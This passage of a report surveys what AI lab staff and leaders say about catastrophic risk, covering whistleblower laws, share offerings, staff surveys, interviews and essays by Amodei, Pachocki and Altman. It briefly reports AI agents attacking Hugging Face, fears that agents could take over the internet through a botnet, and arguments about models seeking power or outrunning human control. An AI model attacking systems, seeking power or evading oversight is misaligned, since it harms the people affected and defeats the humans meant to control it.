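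New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it protects contractors and covers a serious danger to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and most protections for private-sector staff apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. MeriTalk reported that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health and safety, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice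 Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter of support from 22 groups, but the bill was still in committee in early June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which included contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit, was still campaigning for the Act to pass.

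The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives. SB 53 does not, which LawAI considers a serious omission in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The directive can also protect people who go public, if official reports have led to no appropriate action or the public interest is in imminent danger. But it covers only reports of breaches, so it would normally not protect someone who predicts that lawful research will lead to disaster.

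| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, dangers | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, violations | Any employee of a developer it covers | A breach of SB 53 |
| New York law | Employees and contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| Proposed federal Act | AI employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger |
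| EU directive | Workers, contractors and relatives | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act |

### Share offerings

American securities law adds temporary restrictions when a company first sells shares to the public. Until the company publicly files its registration statement, it may not make offers, a term broad enough to include publicity meant to prepare the market. After that filing, it can make oral offers and circulate a preliminary prospectus, which describes its business to investors. Normal disclosure rules return 25 days after the shares start trading, according to Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*.

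Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026. In a brief statement, it said that the filing gave it the option to go public and that it hadn't decided the number or price of the shares, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI then announced its own confidential filing, saying it expected the news to leak, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its 25 days end around 14 December.

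These rules mainly restrict promotion, and a warning that AI could kill everyone is unlikely to help sell shares. Lawyers may still prefer staff to say nothing, because remarks about a new model or the company's prospects could look like publicity or conflict with the prospectus. But the rules didn't stop Anthropic's people from talking about danger. Between the filing and the listing, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing, Nicholas Joseph signed the July letter, and Evan Hubinger publicly estimated the risk of extinction. Some companies also take the restrictions less seriously than others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission usually discourages events that promote a coming offering, yet the website for SpaceX's offering linked to an interview with the company's finance chief, The Information reported.

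Money probably affects what employees say for longer than the quiet period does. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth a combined $232 billion when it listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, although some must hold far more than others. After a listing, a lock-up agreement typically stops insiders from selling for 90 to 180 days. During that time they have a direct interest in the share price, and those who haven't yet earned all their shares also have a reason to keep their jobs.

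Wealth can also free people to speak. An employee who has sold $10 million of shares doesn't need another job in the industry, so they can risk offending people in it. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raises the possibility that many will leave. If they do, the public may hear more criticism from former staff in 2027, and fewer critics may remain inside the company.

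### Hiring, loyalty and departures

A company can act against the wishes of its staff without forbidding anyone to speak. If it considered only its finances, it would prefer a 1% chance of destroying the world to a 2% chance of going bankrupt, since it would lose everything either way. Its employees would much rather risk bankruptcy. But an employee who refuses to work on a dangerous launch may lose their job, and the company can replace them after some delay. A hundred employees refusing together might stop the launch, but each of them has a reason to wait for the other 99. Managers can make a joint refusal harder by keeping information about the risk within one team, so that most staff never learn about it.

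Hiring and departures can have a similar effect even if nobody is pressured. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified researchers, half of them very worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers and 60% of the others are willing to join a lab, it ends up with 100 worried researchers and 300 others. If 40% of the worried group and 20% of the rest then leave within a few years, 60 worried researchers and 240 others remain. The worried group made up 50% of the original pool but makes up only 20% of the remaining staff. A survey of those staff would accurately describe the lab but would be weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

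Amodei's remarks about recruits suggest that people join Anthropic because they are worried, so concern among its staff is partly a result of whom it hires. Differences between companies may therefore reflect who joined as much as what employees learned once inside.

In an online discussion of these mechanisms, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called selective hiring "very real", since many people worried about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and said that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. But Gao saw no need to assume a taboo on discussing the danger. In Gao's experience, most people treat their work as a job and have no strong beliefs about where it is heading. They care about their pay, colleagues and families, and can work next to someone with the opposite view without settling the question. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year that Gao had been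 there, so at any time at least half the staff had joined within the past year, and newcomers from Google and Amazon brought their own cultures with them.

Gao knew of only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and considered his case complicated. Most of the others who left, by Gao's account, had felt sidelined or unhappy. This is evidence against routine purges, but it is consistent with worried people gradually losing influence and leaving. Another participant in the discussion objected that a company that makes such people feel sidelined is filtering them out, whether or not its managers intend to. Gao's account is first-hand, but Gao is one person at one company and may not know why every colleague left or what others chose not to say.

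Loyalty can keep people quiet even if they aren't afraid for their jobs. Employees who accept the argument for participation think their lab's influence makes AI safer. By that reasoning, public criticism that loses the lab customers or political support could make the world more dangerous, so a conscientious employee might complain only internally.

### Publication review and public dissent

Researchers at technology companies generally need approval before publishing a paper about their work. This review protects trade secrets, but it also lets managers stop findings that embarrass the company. In the best-known dispute, in 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the names of Google employees off it. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google then said it had accepted her resignation,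 but Gebru says it fired her.

Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI in October 2025 while he was its head of mission alignment, a job that involved promoting the company's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk to intimidate critics. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy had brought Calvin a subpoena at dinner time, demanding private messages about SB 53.

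Achiam responded on X in a personal capacity, beginning "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also agreed with the company that Musk was out to get it. Kwon defended the subpoenas as a standard part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode.

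*OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. If Adler was right, most staff had stayed silent because they didn't know about them.

Achiam kept his job, but about four months later OpenAI disbanded his team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) dates the news to February 2026. By mid-August he had left, as had the company's head of safety systems and its head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). There is no public evidence that the post led to either change, and his departure is harder to attribute to it because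 others left too. Still, a colleague deciding whether to speak up would see that a critic lost his team within months of posting.

OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule that shifts the burden of proof to the employer probably wouldn't help her, because harm to children from a consumer product generally falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

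## Surveys and research interviews

Employees who criticise their company in public can lose their influence or their job. They risk much less in an anonymous survey or a confidential interview, so researchers can reach people who would never sign a letter or write an essay. But most of this research covers AI researchers in general. There appears to be no published survey of a representative sample of frontier-lab employees, so outsiders don't know what share of lab staff expects a catastrophe or whether that share is growing. To find out, a pollster would need a full staff list from each lab, which only the labs have, and answers from most of a random sample of the people listed.

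### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the approximately 4,271 people it contacted, 738 (17%) replied.

AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5%.

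Few respondents gave an answer close to that median. AI Impacts reported that 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and 25% put it at zero. Only about a quarter gave an answer in between. The mean was 14%, much higher than the median, because some respondents gave very high numbers.

Journalists still use these results. In September 2026 Fortune cited the survey's 5% median, along with a 10% median for disaster through loss of control, and called the second figure close to the estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. But the survey closed in early August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most respondents didn't work at frontier labs. Hubinger's estimate also covered only extinction within a decade, while AI Impacts set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

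*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 survey, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025. This time AI Impacts invited everyone who had published in 2022 at one or more of six leading venues, and offered them $50 each. The invitations went to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Nearly all of them answered the question about five outcomes. AI Impacts also assigned each person at random one of three more direct questions.

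| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

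Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question and AI Impacts thought it might be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 2023 result, because the groups were larger. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen.

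Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Wording probably sways AI researchers less, but they may not mean their numbers precisely either. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% risk estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

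The difference between 5% and 10% therefore supports no strong conclusions. It is safer to conclude that, under all four wordings, most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction.

### Respondents who were both hopeful and worried

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

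Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 33% of all respondents expected good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones and also saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Since 58% of all respondents gave that outcome at least a 5% chance, optimists made up more than half of that group.

The respondents were also less alarmed about AI in some ways than their risk estimates suggest. For example, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. More of them worried about misuse than about machines with the wrong goals. The most common worry was false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

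Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so those who chose faster progress can't have been worried about falling behind a rival. They agreed more about safety research, with 70% in 2023 saying society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

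### Who doesn't answer

AI Impacts could only invite people who had published. Labs can keep research secret for commercial reasons, so someone who works on an unreleased model may have no recent papers and would not have been invited. Invited researchers in industry were also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues looked up the jobs of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

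This may not have changed the results much, because the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among respondents from both industry and universities. But "industry" here includes many companies that don't train frontier models. Citation counts made little difference either. Among respondents whose work had at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% overall. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has claimed that senior lab staff worry more than junior ones, but citations measure a researcher's standing in the field, not rank in a company.

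A more serious problem arises if people's opinions affect whether they reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern.

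AI Impacts tried to keep people with strong views from being overrepresented in its survey. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents, which gave people without strong views a reason to take part. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so the survey didn't mainly attract people with a strong interest in the subject. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a higher median risk of extinction, 9% instead of 5%. Thinking about the risk may have convinced them, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

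An example shows how much non-response could matter in a survey of lab staff. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff. Of these, 600 are worried and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other 1,400 put it at 2%. The average estimate across all staff is 7.4%. The table shows what a pollster would find if the two groups replied at different rates.

| Worried staff who reply | Other staff who reply | Response rate | Average found | Median found |
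|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.4% | 2% |
| 25% | 10% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 17% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 2% |

In the second row, 150 worried people and 140 others reply, so the worried become a narrow majority and the median rises from 2% to 20%. The last two rows have almost the same response rate, and the pollster couldn't tell from the replies alone which was closer to the truth.

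The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 survey. The 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance made up about 6% of everyone invited. The true share could range from 6%, if none of the non-respondents agreed with them, to 91%, if all did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the comparison of respondents with non-respondents suggests that the bias was modest. But that comparison covered jobs, countries and careers, and the non-respondents' opinions remain unknown.

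Self-selected audiences can have very different views from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted one of the AI Impacts questions on extinction. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend an event on AI existential risk are presumably more worried about it than most, although more than two years of AI progress and small changes to the question may also have raised the figure.

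### Experts, forecasters and the public

In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 US adults. Pew recruited the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts at universities were less likely than those at private companies to trust companies to develop AI responsibly. This is some evidence of a divide between industry and academia, but the company experts did not all work at frontier labs.

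The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to affect the United States positively over 20 years, almost the same share as in Pew's study. Among the public, 42% did, far more than in Pew's study. Much of that gap may exist because Pew designed its sample to represent all American adults, while the institute relies on people who agree to take part in forecasting surveys.

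About 73% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The institute also asked about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts, collected in May and June 2026:

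| Chance that AI causes such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about risk is therefore about how fast AI will progress. An expert who accepted both median estimates for 2100 (10% with rapid progress, 2% with slow) and gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would put the overall risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. A lab researcher who agreed with every figure in the table but felt sure of rapid progress would put it at 10%.

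The experts on the panel seem to expect slower progress than lab staff who speak publicly. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and, if that happens, expected it around 2050. The lab employees quoted earlier spoke of two to ten years. However, the definitions differ, and the institute's is strict. It requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

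The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, while the survey was still open.

The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure changes of mind more reliably than AI Impacts, which drew a new sample each time. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The shift was small, even though Axios wrote that the world behind these risk estimates had "changed dramatically" that year. The institute's published medians combine all its experts, so they don't show whether people at labs changed their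 minds more than the others.

### Interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared lab staff directly with academics in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews were about recursive self-improvement. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

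Because of how Field and colleagues recruited participants, the answers from those 20 people don't show that 80% of researchers agree. Some participants were found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through the team's own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The team asked for people who might disagree, but almost everyone they reached had already thought about the subject. The interviews are more useful for understanding why participants held their views.

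Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to AI that does research by itself. Academics more often expected that such AI would need new breakthroughs. One doctoral student argued that the most valuable research ideas are rare and hard to recognise, even for experts with decades of experience, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. A former lab employee, however, said that every two years people had made claims about what AI couldn't do, and "they just turned out to be false".

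The two groups also worked in different cultures. All the lab staff said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that managers encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that the company's leaders "talk openly" about the worries and raise them unprompted. By contrast, a doctoral student said that academics who bring up such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought that academics feared for their funding.

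This doesn't necessarily contradict Leo Gao's impression that most people at OpenAI had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading. People who agree to a long interview about self-improving AI are likely to be the ones who often discuss it at work.

One possible reason the groups disagree is that lab staff know more, since they see unreleased models and results. Participants also mentioned a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave universities for labs. Both sides have incentives too, since labs need to impress investors and academics need to satisfy sceptical reviewers. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a lab would help separate these explanations. If access to evidence mattered most, new employees who arrived as sceptics should change their minds within a year or two. The four former lab employees had mixed views about how clear the path was,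 but four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they disagreed.

Anonymity let participants speculate about their own employers in ways companies wouldn't in an announcement. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that could speed up AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The reasons for expecting internal use were mostly commercial. Selling such a model would help competitors and use up computing power the lab could spend on its own research. One former employee estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. A lab researcher thought that if a company did keep such a model to itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". A start-up founder disagreed that labs would keep these models internal, because they have to show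 investors growing revenue.

Although the 25 participants agreed that the risk was severe, they were also split over red lines, thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One objection was that a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, would no longer match the danger it was supposed to measure. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a lab has automated its research, either instead of red lines or alongside them.

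Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random and that one person chose the categories for the answers. They used Claude to sort participants' positions for their charts. The study included seven current employees from up to five companies, so it can't show how the labs differ.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about how Claude was changing their work. About half of the survey responses came through posts in internal chat channels. For the rest, the company messaged 207 people across 20 teams, and 31% replied. It published the results in December 2025 as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

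Employees said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Many enjoyed being able to take on tasks outside their speciality. They also worried about losing the skills they would need to check Claude's work, and some missed getting questions from junior colleagues, who now asked Claude instead. Several were hopeful about the next few years but expected AI to make them irrelevant in the end, and one said it felt like coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job.

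These doubts are more believable because Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish them. The productivity figures call for more caution because they are employees' own estimates and help promote the company's product. The answers weren't anonymous, so staff had a reason to avoid saying anything their employer would dislike. The research also left out people who had already resigned over their objections.

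The study was about daily work, so it can't show how many employees think Anthropic is making the world more dangerous or should stop training stronger models. Even if the company asked them about this, outsiders would have to trust it to publish an embarrassing answer. An independent pollster could solve much of this problem by using Anthropic's staff list, keeping individual replies from managers and agreeing in advance to publish the totals.

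### Off-the-record conversations

Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who studies the culture of the AI industry, held informal interviews with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers. She spoke with each for about an hour and asked how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI. She described the conversations in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that has a podcast.

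She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, and most said they had no idea. People with very different politics told her they expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and that the young would have an especially hard time. Few of the comments on the July 2026 letter mentioned jobs. The letter's subject partly explains this, but lab staff may also be more willing to predict mass unemployment when nobody can quote them by name.

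In the interview, Sun said it was not uncommon for lab researchers to think AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that she probably wouldn't build it if she believed that. She had asked the researchers why they were building it. The most common answer was that success would bring a far better world, with cures for all diseases, cheap goods and no need to do demeaning work. Many also gave the labs' familiar public argument that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, so they might as well be there to make it safer.

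Some researchers also joined labs for a reason that appears less often in public statements. They wanted a financial stake in AI before it made human labour worth much less, so that they and their families wouldn't end up in what people in Silicon Valley call the "permanent underclass". Sun says most of them use the phrase half-jokingly, but she has met enough young people who chose a lab job for this reason to think it affects where talent goes. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs.

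This motive may lead people who fear AI to build it anyway. Someone who expects AI to destroy most jobs has a stronger reason to acquire shares in an AI company, so greater pessimism about the economy could make these employees more likely to stay.

A few influential people in the wider AI community told Sun they didn't much care whether humans remained in control. One said he worried more about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Sun doesn't think this is a common view at the labs. Her interviewer suspected that such remarks were mostly posturing. Sun agreed that some exaggeration was likely, but she thinks jokes let people express beliefs that would otherwise be taboo.

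Nobody can check her account against the conversations, and she hasn't published a count of who said what. She also shares social circles with many of the people she interviewed, which probably made them more candid but limited who she met. Her conversations show that some lab researchers hold these views in private, but not how many.

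## Essays and interviews by lab leaders

Chief executives are less free to be frank in their essays than employees are in an anonymous survey, because customers, investors, officials and their own staff read the essays, and critics compare each one with the last. The essays are therefore a poor guide to what leaders privately fear, but the best record of how their public positions have changed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has left the fullest record.

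### How Amodei changed his position

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described what powerful AI could do if people managed the risks. He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He wrote that he had until then talked more about the dangers because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the size of the risks depended on what people did. He later wrote that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, and that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to do so.

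*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the dangers of AI. Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought a national security adviser would worry about five things: the country's own intentions, terrorists using its skills, a dictator or company using it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very rapid change.

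The first worry is about alignment. Amodei described the pessimistic argument that, because gaining power helps with nearly all of the varied tasks a model is trained on, the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humans. He objected that this assumes a model with one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He still expected some models to develop persistent and destructive behaviour, for instance by imitating rebellious machines in science fiction. He considered misalignment a real risk, but denied that anyone could show from first principles that it was inevitable or even probable.

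He was blunter about slowing down, and called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with them. He saw room only for a "slight moderation" in pace. Export controls on chips could hold autocracies back for a few years, and democratic countries could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

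By June, Amodei thought the dangers were concrete enough for binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved to be a serious cybersecurity risk. He now wanted rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei compared current models to aircraft and later ones, which might need much tougher rules, to nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

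Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons:

1. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. If this continued unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.
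2. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He said that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and that every lab should act as if the attack had been its own.

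Amodei also used simpler language on television, as in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026).

The first reason can't have surprised him much. In a January essay he had written that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work, and that in one or two years a generation of models might build the next by itself. The second reason, an attack on a real company, meets a condition he had set in the same essay, that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

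But neither reason addresses Amodei's January argument that a slowdown couldn't work. Greater danger might make rivals more willing to cooperate, yet he had argued that AI's economic and military value would keep them going. The September plan avoids this problem by starting with steps one company can take alone. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei's proposals changed less than his language did, since the second step closely resembles the "slight moderation" of January.

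Other labs' leaders quickly agreed, and within nine hours on 12 September the four biggest labs had all endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These endorsements weaken the January claim that competitors would simply carry on, but only to the extent that they can be trusted. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned in its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

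In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for a law that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

It is hard to tell how much Amodei wants AI development to slow. If dangerous capabilities are 24 months away at the present speed, labs would have to slow to between two-thirds and half of that speed to gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, which would stretch the 24 months to 43. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait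 before using new models for AI research, he revised his figure to 85 km/h, which would stretch the 24 months to about 25. Häggström wants the driver to stop, and Lifland also argues for an early pause.

### Pachocki's reasons for continuing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* six days before Amodei's September essay. Its best-known claim is that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A lab could continue at maximum speed for a little longer, or at a lower speed indefinitely, without contradicting this claim. One headline in Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) dropped the words "for much longer", which made the claim sound like a demand to slow down at once.

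Pachocki supports continuing AI development partly to defend against other people's AI, but also because he believes that safety and capabilities research have usually advanced together. OpenAI could monitor models' written reasoning, for example, only after it had built models that reason in writing. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, researchers will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise. OpenAI therefore wants to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment.

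This plan would require people to trust the automated researcher or be able to check its work, and Pachocki reports that checking is getting harder. He hopes to manage this by having researchers make a documented case that each more capable system is safe before they go further. That could work if alignment improves at least as fast as capabilities. He considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but warns that progress on alignment may not keep up.

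His third reason is competition. OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks a lab can't stay at the frontier otherwise. He stresses that this doesn't make greatly accelerating the research the right choice for the field as a whole. He is helping his company do something he doubts all companies should do, and few lab leaders have described this prisoner's dilemma so plainly. On the day his essay appeared, as Constantin noted, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

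### Altman's writing since 2015

Sam Altman's essays are shorter than Amodei's and cover a longer period. Extinction gradually became less prominent in them.

| Date | Text | What Altman wrote about danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | *Machine intelligence, part 1* | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | OpenAI will "operate as if these risks are existential" |
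| September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | The future "will not be an entirely positive story" |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | People must solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He wrote that year that a superhuman machine wouldn't have to be evil to kill everyone, since it might not care about people while pursuing some other goal. In the essay's second part, published less than a week later, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He described an early version of pacing in his 2023 essay, writing that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

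*The Gentle Singularity* has a very different mood. Altman wrote that the "takeoff" had started and called AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but he didn't mention extinction. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term interests. He expected most of daily life to go on much as before, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes.

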